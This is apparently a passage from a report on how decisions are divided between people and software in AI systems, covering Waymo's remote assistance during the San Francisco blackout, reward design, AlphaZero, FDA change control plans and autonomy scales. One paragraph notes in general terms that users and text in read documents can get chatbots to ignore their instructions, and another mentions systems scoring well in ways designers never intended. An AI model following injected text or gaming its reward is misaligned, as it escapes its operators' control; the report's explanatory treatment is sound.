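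California's single decision to ban freeway driving affected the route of every trip that would have used a freeway, while a choice of lane usually matters for a few seconds. But decisions higher in the table don't always matter more than those below them. A bad choice of lane can kill a road worker, and a change to the service area may add only a few streets.

Decisions also differ in how often they come up. If a robotaxi's software set the speed only once a second, a half-hour trip would involve 1,800 decisions about speed and one about the destination. By this count, the software makes nearly all the decisions, but ordinary cruise control would also make a large share of them.

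Outsiders can't adjust the tally for how often remote staff step in, because all seven companies refused to disclose this when Markey's office asked. McNamara wrote that Waymo's cars now send fewer help requests per mile, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Both claims are plausible, but he withheld the figures as trade secrets.

An assessor learns more by checking who makes the decisions that could change the task. At Waymo, people choose the destination, the service area and the standard of good driving. The software comes closest to setting a task when it sends an empty car somewhere to wait, and it does that for the company's purposes. If a future version could change the destination with a passenger on board, that decision would matter more than any number of new decisions about speed.

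### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited for answers on already jammed streets.

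At least three of them got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) account of a later city hearing. Waymo admitted at the hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers to the hotline for emergency crews. Smart Cities Dive reports that during the blackout Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

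The row for calling for help doesn't show that this could happen. Each car followed a reasonable rule, to ask if unsure, but all the cars relied on the same pool of agents. The list lacks a row for how many agents are on duty, which Waymo's managers decide in advance. Two months later McNamara wrote that a request takes seconds on average, but that average doesn't show how long requests take when a whole city's cars ask at once. Wherever a system depends on people, the assessor should also write down how many requests those people can handle at once.

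Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that this was an "operational management failure". The decision list only partly supports his view. Managers were responsible for staffing, but developers had decided how unsure a car must be before it asks, and Waymo's response included a software update that gives the cars more context about regional power cuts.

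Some of the stranded robotaxis were also blocking one another. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if they treat each car as independent. A list of decisions for a single car would leave out the order in which to move several cars.

### Common errors

Remote staff are easy to leave out of the list because nobody on the street can see them. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus picking up pupils. The software sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Nobody crashed, and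 five other vehicles also passed the bus.

A list that left out remote staff would attribute this decision to the driving software. That is formally right, since the software could have rejected the agent's answer, but in practice the agent's "No" seems to have decided the matter. Markey's office cites the case to challenge the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances are easier to believe about suggested paths than about answers to factual questions, because a car can check a path against its own sensors, as the one that waited for the cyclist did. If a car asks about a bus because it can't tell whether the signals are on, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The assessor should therefore enter the decision as "driving software, on a remote agent's answer".

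Leaving out dispatch software leads to the opposite mistake, crediting the car with a choice the software made. Someone who sees an empty taxi cross town and park may think the car decided to go there. Empty trips are common. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

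Another error is to confuse choosing a route with choosing a destination. After the freeway ban, Waymo's software had to route cars along surface streets, but passengers still picked the addresses. Remote assistance can cause a similar confusion. SAE International allows a remote assistant to give a car revised goals or tasks, such as a new path around roadworks, but counts choosing the destination and departure time as dispatching, even if the same person does both jobs. The list should therefore record who made each decision and the role they were acting in.

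Finally, a list needs a date because the service it describes can change. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026, began restoring them in late July and stopped them again in November. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000. Far more cars would then be waiting for remote help unless Waymo hired more agents or the cars requested help less often.

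## What developers fix before the system runs

Waymo's developers decide what counts as good driving before each software release. For most AI systems, developers make at least six choices before the system runs. They pick an objective, a learning algorithm, a model class (the general form of the program, whose details training fills in), the training data, an action space (the full set of outputs open to the system) and an operating domain. These choices determine which actions are possible and which ones score well, without specifying individual actions.

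### What training can change

Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Developers would normally use supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have already labelled. They collect $n$ X-rays, each written $x_i$ and each with a radiologist's label $y_i$, and look for the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

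Here $f$ is the model class, such as a neural network with a particular arrangement of layers, and $\theta$ is all its weights. The loss $L$ is higher the worse the model's answer is, judged against the radiologist's label. The best weights, $\theta^*$, have the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples. Developers who consider missed pneumonias worse than false alarms can multiply the loss on missed cases by five, which tends to make the trained model answer "pneumonia" more often.

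Tasks with many steps often have no list of right answers. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and collects a score. They look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

A policy $\pi$ maps the system's observations to actions, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything that chance affects. *Learning efficient haptic shape exploration with a rigid tactile sensor array* uses this set-up to train an artificial agent to identify objects by touch, with a reward of 1 for a correct classification and 0 otherwise. The set-up also includes the possible states, the allowed actions $A$ and the transition probabilities $P$, which give the chance that an action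 leads from one state to another.

| Symbol | What it is | Where it comes from | Can the system change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | Weights | Training | Yes, during training; usually not afterwards |
| $\pi$ | Policy | Training | Yes, during training; usually not afterwards |
| $f$ | Model class | Developers | No |
| $L$ | Loss | Developers | No |
| $x_i, y_i$ | Examples and labels | Developers and the people who label the data | No |
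| $r$ | Reward rule | Developers | No, though its actions affect how much reward it collects |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor | Developers | No |
| $A$ | Action space | Developers and the hardware | No |
| $P$ | Transition probabilities | The physical world or a simulator | No, though its actions affect which states come up |

In ordinary training, developers set the reward rule and the system doesn't change it, though there are exceptions. Collecting more reward is different from changing the rule, though the two are easily confused. A cleaning robot that finds a dirtier room collects more points under the same rule. A system that finds a way to score well that its designers never wanted is usually still scored by the same rule, too.

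### How a step cost picks a room

For example, a cleaning robot might have enough charge for one room per run. Its developers give it 1 point for each unit of dirt it collects and subtract a fixed number of points for each step. The near room holds 3 units of dirt and takes 10 steps, and the far room holds 8 units and takes 60 steps.

| Cost per step | Near room | Far room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
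| 0.05 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 8 − 3 = 5 | Far room |
| 0.10 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 | Tie |
| 0.15 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 8 − 9 = −1 | Near room |
| 0.35 | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 | 8 − 21 = −13 | Stay on the charger, for 0 |

The robot chose the room, since its software compared the totals during the run and no person picked between them. But the choice depended on the penalty the developers had set. With a penalty of 0.35, the robot wouldn't clean at all, and its owner might conclude that it had given up the job, when it was doing what earned the highest score.

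Which room the robot cleans depends both on how much dirt it finds and on how the developers weighted dirt against steps before they had seen the flat. If the far room held only 5 units of dirt, it would be worth 2 points with a step penalty of 0.05, and the robot would clean the near room instead.

The discount factor can have the same effect. Suppose the developers drop the step cost and the robot gets all its points when it finishes a room. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the near room is worth $3 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 2.7, and the far room $8 \times 0.99^{60}$, or about 4.4. With $\gamma$ at 0.97, the values fall to about 2.2 and 1.3, and the robot goes to the near room instead.

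Real systems also use a penalty for each step. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaTensor, which found ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) by playing a single-player game. Any sequence of moves that reduces the starting array to zeros gives a correct method, and fewer moves make a faster one. The researchers wanted short methods, so they set a reward of −1 per move and capped the number of moves.

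### Where the objective goes after training

Once the X-ray model's average loss is low enough, the developers freeze its weights and install it at the hospital. They have no reason to install the loss function with it, because new X-rays arrive without labels to compare against.

A trained, frozen network therefore usually contains no objective that anyone could edit. Training used the objective to adjust the weights, so its effects are spread over all of them. The X-ray model turns an image into a probability by a long series of multiplications and additions, with no step that looks up a goal or could rewrite one. A network may still learn something that works like a goal of its own, and this report discusses the evidence on that alongside the cases of unexpected behaviour.

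The missing objective also makes the model harder for people to adjust, because it contains no penalty for missed pneumonias that they could raise from five to ten. If the hospital decides that missed pneumonias matter more than it first thought, the developers have to retrain the model or change how the hospital uses its output, for example by flagging every X-ray with a probability of pneumonia above 20 per cent instead of 50.

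Systems that plan during operation, by contrast, still need at least part of their objective after release. The cleaning robot compares the rooms on each run, so its software has to store the step cost. An engineer could change that setting with an update, and the robot's own software could change it if the developers had given it write access. An assessor should ask whether any part of the objective is still present after release and, if so, who or what can write to it.

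### The other five constraints

The learning algorithm turns scores into new weights. It rules out less than the objective does, but it affects which weights training reaches, because many sets of weights can fit the same X-rays almost equally well. It also determines whether learning stops at release. It leaves open what the model learns from the examples, which might be a shadow on the lung or a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

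The model class sets firmer limits. A network with two outputs, one for each label, can't report a broken rib, however many broken ribs appear in its training images. If its only input is an image, it can't use the patient's age unless the age shows in the image. Within those limits, it can still represent an enormous number of rules for reading an X-ray.

Training data limits a system less strictly. It can make good performance on unfamiliar cases unlikely, but it doesn't prevent the system from producing an answer. A model trained only on X-rays of adults will still produce an answer for a child's X-ray, and that answer may be wrong. The labels define what the model should treat as correct. If the radiologists who labelled the images tended to overlook early pneumonia, a model that matched their labels perfectly would too.

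The action space is usually the strictest limit, since a system can't produce an output outside it. A robot vacuum with wheels and a brush can't open a window. But a short list of actions can still allow many different behaviors if the system can combine them in sequence, as chess moves combine into a vast number of possible games. An output's effect also depends on what people connect it to. The word "pneumonia" on a doctor's screen is advice, but the same output sent to the pharmacy's ordering system could start a course of antibiotics.

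Developers can enforce a system's operating domain in software or only state it in the instructions. Waymo's software keeps its taxis inside the mapped area, but a manual that reserves an X-ray model for adults doesn't prevent a doctor from uploading a child's scan. In both cases, the system still has to deal with whatever happens inside the domain, including things its developers didn't anticipate.

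### What AlphaZero learned and what it was given

AlphaZero is a good test of these distinctions because people often describe it as a program that taught itself chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. It learned without human games to copy or hand-written advice about good positions.

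The developers supplied the rules of each game and a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They also supplied the search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and concentrates on moves that look promising or that it has explored less. They decided how to present the board to the network, defined a chess action space of 4,672 moves (64 squares times 73 kinds of move), and blocked illegal moves.

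They also wrote the loss that training minimises:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The network takes a position and outputs $v$, a prediction of the result, and $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each move. The first term penalises the gap between $v$ and the actual result $z$. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities produced by the search. The last term penalises large weights, and the developers set the strength of that penalty with $c$.

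AlphaZero learned the weights $\theta$, and through them which moves to consider and how to judge a position. Nobody at DeepMind gave it this knowledge. During its 44 million training games, it discovered the 12 most common human openings and played them often. It then beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, in 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

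The developers still had to choose the value of a draw, which works much like the robot's step cost. If AlphaZero can either take a certain draw, worth 0, or gamble on a line that wins 40 per cent of the time and loses 60 per cent, worth −0.2 on average, it should take the draw. If the developers had scored a draw as −1, the gamble would be better, and the program would probably have learned a more reckless style.

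AlphaZero's developers also decided when it could resign, although giving up a game looks like dropping the task. None of the 4,672 moves is a resignation, and the developers added a separate rule that let AlphaZero resign in the test matches at a 5 per cent win rate.

AlphaZero is also an exception to the usual pattern with frozen networks, because part of its objective is still present during play. When a simulated game in AlphaZero's search reaches an end, ordinary code outside the network scores it using the rules. Although the same learning algorithm worked for all three games, Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each one, so each copy played only one game.

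### When machines discover the learning algorithm

AlphaZero's developers wrote its learning algorithm themselves, and for a long time that was true of nearly every system. In *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report the clearest exception, a learning rule called DiscoRL that came out of an automated process.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, experts write the loss function as an equation. Oh and colleagues replaced the equation with a second neural network, the meta-network, which computes the loss from an agent's predictions and rewards. The meta-network began with random weights, so its learning rule was random at first. A large population of agents learned using this rule, each in its own environment. The researchers' program estimated how well the agents performed, adjusted the meta-network to improve their performance, and repeated the process.

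The first version of DiscoRL, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games and also worked in environments not used to discover it. A later version, Disco103, was discovered using more varied environments. DiscoRL matched or beat leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks. The agents also made some predictions whose meaning the researchers had not specified. The team later found that these contained information about upcoming events, such as large rewards.

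DiscoRL shows that developers don't always specify the method, but it doesn't show a system choosing its task. An agent that uses DiscoRL to learn a puzzle game still gets its reward from that game. People also chose the outer objective (the agents' performance), the environments, the form of the meta-network and the procedure for adjusting it. In a list of who made each decision, the entry for the learning algorithm would change from "developers" to "automated discovery, judged by the developers' measure of performance". The discovered algorithm is also much harder for an engineer to read, because it is stored in a network's weights instead of written as an equation.

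Earlier work comes closer to a machine that edits its own objective. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), a single agent revises its inner objective while it learns, so that the objective can suit different stages of training. The researchers ran the method separately on each of 57 Atari games. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a system that learned a complete update rule from many agents' lifetimes, but the agents themselves didn't alter the rule.

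That agent adjusts its inner objective to do better on an outer loss, which the researchers fixed. The inner objective is part of the method, much as "climb above the trees" was part of the drone's search for a hiker. Someone who read only that the agent "learns its own objective" might call it autonomous under ISO/IEC's definition, which depends on whether a system can modify its goal. An assessor who hears that a system changes its objective should therefore ask what score the changes have to improve and who set that score.

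These techniques may become more common. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that it is increasingly popular to learn algorithms from data instead of designing them by hand. Developers could also automate the choice of outer objective, but the process that chose it would need its own standard. The human decision would then be further from the system's behaviour and harder to trace.

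### Learning after deployment

Some systems keep learning while in use, so $\theta$ changes after the developers finish testing. This particularly worries medical regulators. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains that if an algorithm keeps learning, it could drift from the version the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. When the FDA issued guidance on the problem in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't adapt over time.

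The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the specific changes planned, the methods for retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with pass marks fixed in advance, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition keeps this structure and, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

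A plan can allow more than new weights. In its questions for manufacturers, the FDA mentions changes to a model's architecture, inputs and even loss function, so a manufacturer might replace $f$, $x$ and $L$ as well as $\theta$. By law, though, the changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer can therefore change nearly everything about the method, if people agreed to the changes beforehand, but not the task.

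One of the hypothetical devices the FDA uses to illustrate the limits is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows its manufacturer to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. In one scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, which nobody had planned. The manufacturer can't advertise the device for that purpose without a new submission. Even after the model gains the ability, the company and the regulator must each make a decision before the device's task changes.

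In another example, software that analyses skin lesions may start working with new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications. Without a new submission, it may not switch to heat-sensing cameras, because they provide a new kind of input, or start advising patients directly, because they are a new kind of user.

The FDA will also consider plans under which software installs the changes automatically, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. Updates may differ between hospitals. When they do, a decision list with only a product name and a date is too vague, because two hospitals could be running different models on the same day.

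Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software goes back to version 1. This fallback is a fixed rule, like the one that sends a robot vacuum to its charger.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 cases of the disease, three more than version 1, and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217 patients. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Version 2 still passed, because the plan only required it to meet the original device's targets for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms, and to be no more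 than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either. It would have failed if the plan had required a statistically significant improvement. Here too, the outcome depended on thresholds that people chose in advance, although the developers couldn't choose how the new model would score.

Such plans are still fairly uncommon. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found them in 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. The paper also cites a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were described as having abilities beyond their cleared uses. It seems a device's task can grow through its marketing, without any change to the software.

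### Narrow by training or narrow by restriction

Fibresolve is narrow because of how its developers built and trained it. A company can also start with a general-purpose model and narrow its use. For example, a railway might take a model that can write essays and computer programs and instruct it to answer only questions about train times. Passengers might be able to use it only for train times, but the model would still have its other abilities.

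Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose in *Separating Capability from Permission* that organisations assess what an AI agent can do separately from what they allow it to do. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and their example is a data engineering agent that the company rates as highly capable but deliberately holds to a lower level of autonomy. They compare it to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval. The approach is sensible, but it works only if the restrictions hold.

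Instructions are the weaker kind of restriction. The railway's instruction and the passenger's question both reach the model as text, and the same network processes them. The action space still allows the model to write a poem. Whether it keeps to train times depends on how reliably its training has made it follow instructions, and users have often found wordings that get chatbots to ignore their instructions. Text in a web page or document that the model reads can have the same effect.

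Permissions are stronger, because separate software enforces them. If the railway's model can read the timetable database but has no account that can alter it, a passenger can't get it to cancel a train, however they word the request. But people sometimes grant too many permissions, and a permission can cover more than the person granting it intended. A model allowed to send emails to confirm bookings can send emails about anything, unless somebody has also restricted the contents.

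Both are weaker than narrowness by training, because if a restriction on the railway's model fails, the user gets a working general-purpose model. If someone gives the X-ray model a photograph of a contract, it returns a meaningless probability of pneumonia. Lifting an instruction takes one sentence, whereas turning an X-ray model into a contract reader would take new data, new outputs and new training. An assessor can also list every possible output of the X-ray model, but not of a model that writes text.

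Further training on railway questions would put the model in between. It might answer other questions less often or less well, but it would still produce text. Its developers would have to test which of its old abilities remained.

Restriction still has uses. Zheng and colleagues point out that people can reverse the changes a coding agent makes in a version-controlled repository, but not the commands an agent sends to an industrial chemical process. An instruction backed by regular checks may be enough for the repository. A company that must use a general model in a chemical plant should at least have separate software that blocks dangerous commands, and the decision list should name the people who can switch that software off.

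## Levels of autonomy and what they measure

The decision list for Waymo has eleven rows. A regulator sorting hundreds of products, or a buyer comparing two cars, would usually prefer one number, and engineers have been supplying such numbers since the 1970s. A scale of autonomy is a set of numbered levels, each with a description, and an assessor rates a system by finding the description that fits it. Most scales measure how people and machines divide the work of carrying out a task, though they measure it in different ways. A high number is weak evidence about who chose the task.

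### Placing a system on a scale

SAE J3016 is the easiest scale to apply, because its levels follow from a few questions about the driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed and reacting to traffic, but not choosing the destination. The assessor rates each feature separately, since one car may have several at different levels. For each feature, the assessor asks whether it steers, controls speed or does both for a sustained period; whether it also watches the road and responds to what happens there; whether it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong; and whether it works only on certain roads or in certain conditions.

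| SAE level | What the feature does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or steps in briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | Takes over when the feature asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving and can stop safely by itself, in limited conditions | Nothing |
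| 5 | The same, wherever a typical driver could manage | Nothing |

A driverless taxi that operates only within one mapped city is at level 4, however well it drives, because level 5 requires a system with no such limits.

SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively identify a driving feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. A level 5 feature remains at level 5 even if it meets one road it can't handle. A prototype designed for level 4 is at level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. If the user of a level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature stays at level 3 and the user is still responsible for taking over. The level therefore describes the intended division of labour between the feature and its user, and crash records are needed to judge how well the car drives.

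A higher level doesn't mean more advanced technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. For this reason, SAE International calls its levels nominal, meaning that the numbers work like names, and rejects fractions such as 2.5. I think "nominal" is slightly too strong, since each step from 1 to 5 either increases the machine's share of the work or removes a limit on it.

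### Who decides and who finds out

The best-known general scale came out of research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Their scale has ten levels, which describe how a person and a computer might share a job such as recovering an object from the seabed.

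| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only carries out what the human has worked out |
| 2 | Helps to find the options |
| 3 | Finds options and suggests one |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives the human time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
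| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the human asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the human should know |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to report |

The scale measures two things. Up to level 6, the levels differ mainly in who selects and approves the action. From level 7 to 9, the computer does the same work, and the levels differ only in when it informs the human. A company could therefore move a machine from level 7 to level 8 by turning off its automatic notifications.

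Level 10 is unusual among the levels in all the scales discussed here because it gives the computer some control over the task. The computer decides whether to do the job, so it can at least drop it. Later summaries often omit this detail and describe level 10 as a computer that decides everything and ignores the human, which could also describe a machine with a fixed task and no off switch.

Sheridan later helped to split the scale up by function. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each function its own range from fully manual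 to fully automatic.

The result is a profile with four entries. In the hospital that uses the pneumonia software, a radiographer takes the X-ray, the model analyses it, and a doctor chooses a treatment and starts it. Analysis is highly automated and the other three functions aren't. If the hospital connected the model's output to the pharmacy's ordering system, the entries for choosing and carrying out an action would rise sharply, although the model would be the same. A single number for "the AI" probably wouldn't show that change. None of the four functions covers choosing the task, so the profile would look the same whoever had decided that the hospital should screen for pneumonia.

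### Counting the difficulty of the mission

NIST's ALFUS framework, the source of the definition of autonomy based on assigned goals, rates an unmanned system on its independence from humans, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its environment. The scale runs from a machine that a person operates by remote control on a simple job to one that handles the hardest missions in the hardest environments with almost no human involvement.

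Rating a machine's mission and environment as well as its independence avoids giving top marks to a trivial machine just because nobody has to help it, but it also makes a single summary score hard to interpret. Suppose an assessor gives a robot vacuum 9 out of 10 for independence, 1 for its mission and 2 for its environment, and gives a bomb-disposal robot that a soldier steers through rubble 1, 5 and 6. Both average 4, even though the vacuum does an easy job alone and the bomb-disposal robot depends on the soldier for almost all of a difficult one. The three ratings are therefore useful only if the assessor reports them separately.

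Mission complexity is separate from the choice of task. Searching a collapsed building is a more complex mission than patrolling a fence, but the operator assigns both.

### Surgical robots

In *Science Robotics*, Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed autonomy levels for medical robots, similar to the SAE levels. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements. At level 1 it gives some guidance or mechanical support while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At level 2 the surgeon starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot completes it. At level 3 the robot produces one or more plans, and the surgeon chooses or approves one. A level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a level 5 robot performs an entire operation without a human.

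Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used a closely related scale to rate 49 robots that the US regulator had cleared from 2015 to 2023. They put 86 per cent at level 1, where a human surgeon is in continuous control, and three robots (6 per cent) at level 3, the highest level any of them reached. The finding is a useful corrective to talk of robot surgeons. However, the figures count product types and don't measure how many operations each robot performs or how safely it performs them.

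Level 4 is the hardest to classify because "medical decisions" could mean two things. The robot could be deciding where to cut in an operation that a doctor has ordered, which is a matter of method, or deciding that the patient needs a different operation, which would change the task. An assessor would have to find out which decisions the robot's makers had in mind.

Labels shared between scales can also be misleading. Level 3 is called "conditional" in both surgery and driving, but in a level 3 car the machine drives and the person has to be ready to take over, whereas in level 3 surgery the machine proposes what to do and the person approves it before the machine acts.

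### Scales for AI agents

AI agents (software that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, usually built on a language model) have prompted new scales of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They name each of the five levels after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same software and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

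At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments on the agent's plan and sources but can't edit its work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs a password or permission for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, with an activity log and an emergency off switch.

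The software is equally capable in all five versions, so the level is a design choice, as it is for cars. Unlike SAE International, Feng and colleagues think a test could establish the level. An evaluator would run the agent on a set of tasks with no help and call the agent level 5 if it reached a chosen pass mark. If it failed, the evaluator would repeat the test with simple approvals, then with advice, and so on until the agent passed.

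This test doesn't quite fit the paper's definition. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone belongs at level 5 by definition, because its developers designed it to run without a user, but it would fail the first round of the test and get a lower level. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is largely a matter of capability, but the paper's main argument is that developers can set autonomy independently of capability.

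Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, instead name their levels after the AI's role, numbered from 0 to 5: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Their "consultant", at level 2, is an AI that a person asks for advice, whereas the "consultant" at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale is a person whom the agent consults. Morris and colleagues describe collaboration as including the coordination of goals as well as tasks, so an AI at their level 3 may have some influence over what it and the person are trying to do. They describe the top level only as fully autonomous AI, which leaves open who picks the goal.

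Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent separately for autonomy, goal complexity, generality and its effect on its environment. Goal complexity is how elaborate a goal the agent can pursue, for example whether it has to break the goal into many parts. A chess program can be highly autonomous while pursuing one simple goal. Separate ratings improve on a single number, but they don't show whether the agent chose its goal, since it could score high on both autonomy and goal complexity while working on an elaborate goal that a manager typed in.

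*Defining AI Agents* comes closer. It treats autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and lists the ability to "form, understand, and achieve objectives" separately, under goal-directed behaviour. Forming an objective is choosing a task, at least when the objective isn't just a step towards someone else's. But goal-directed behaviour also covers achieving objectives, so a drone that reliably reaches the coordinates it was given would get credit for it without having formed an objective.

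ExxonMobil's framework rates capability and permission on separate five-level scales. Capability runs from C1, for a model that recognises patterns when called on, to C5, for a system that could run an entire operation. Zheng and colleagues describe the permission levels, A1 to A5, by what people do. At A1, people carry out the work with the agent's help; at A2, they give instructions and act on its advice; at A3, they supervise its actions; at A4, they set goals and constraints; and at A5, they set only policies. A system's permission level may not exceed its capability level, so a C3 system may go no higher than A3.

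Both deployed systems they describe run one level below the ceiling set by their capability. The data engineering agent is at C4 but has permission only for A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is at C3, but the company keeps it at A2, where it can only advise, because installing a wrongly sized part down a well can't be undone.

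A5 matters most for task-setting. If people write only a policy, such as "keep the refinery supplied at reasonable cost", the agent has to work out which goals to pursue this week. Whether that counts as choosing the task depends on how much the policy leaves open. A vague policy leaves the agent much of the choice, but a detailed one may amount to a long description of one task. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, where people still define the work.

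### Which levels concern the choice of task

| Scale | What it measures | Does any level concern choosing the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | Who selects and approves actions, and what the human hears | Yes, in part: at 10 the computer can decline the job |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, four functions | How far each function is automatic | No |
| SAE International, 0–5 | Who drives, who handles failures, and where | No; the driving task excludes the choice of destination |
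| NIST's ALFUS, three axes | Independence, mission complexity, environmental complexity | No; an operator or another system assigns the goal |
| Yang and colleagues, 0–5 | The surgeon's and robot's shares of an operation | Unclear at 4 and 5 |
| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | The user's involvement | No; a user makes the request at every level |
| Morris and colleagues, 0–5 | The AI's role in working with a person | Partly at 3; unclear at 5 |
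| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, four ratings | Independence and complexity of goals, among others | Not directly |
| Zheng and colleagues, C1–C5 and A1–A5 | Ability and permission | Partly at A5, depending on the policy |

Feng and colleagues allow an AI agent's user to be another AI agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot then becomes the user of a specialist medical agent. The medical agent hasn't set its own task, but no human wrote the request it received. An assessor who finds that a system didn't set its own task would still have to trace the chain of requests back to see whether a person started it.

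Their level 5 also covers very different systems. The published examples include Voyager, an agent that proposes its own next targets in the game Minecraft. The imaginary report-writer at the same level works only on its user's question. The level alone therefore doesn't show whether a system has any choice over what to do next.

### One vacuum on four scales

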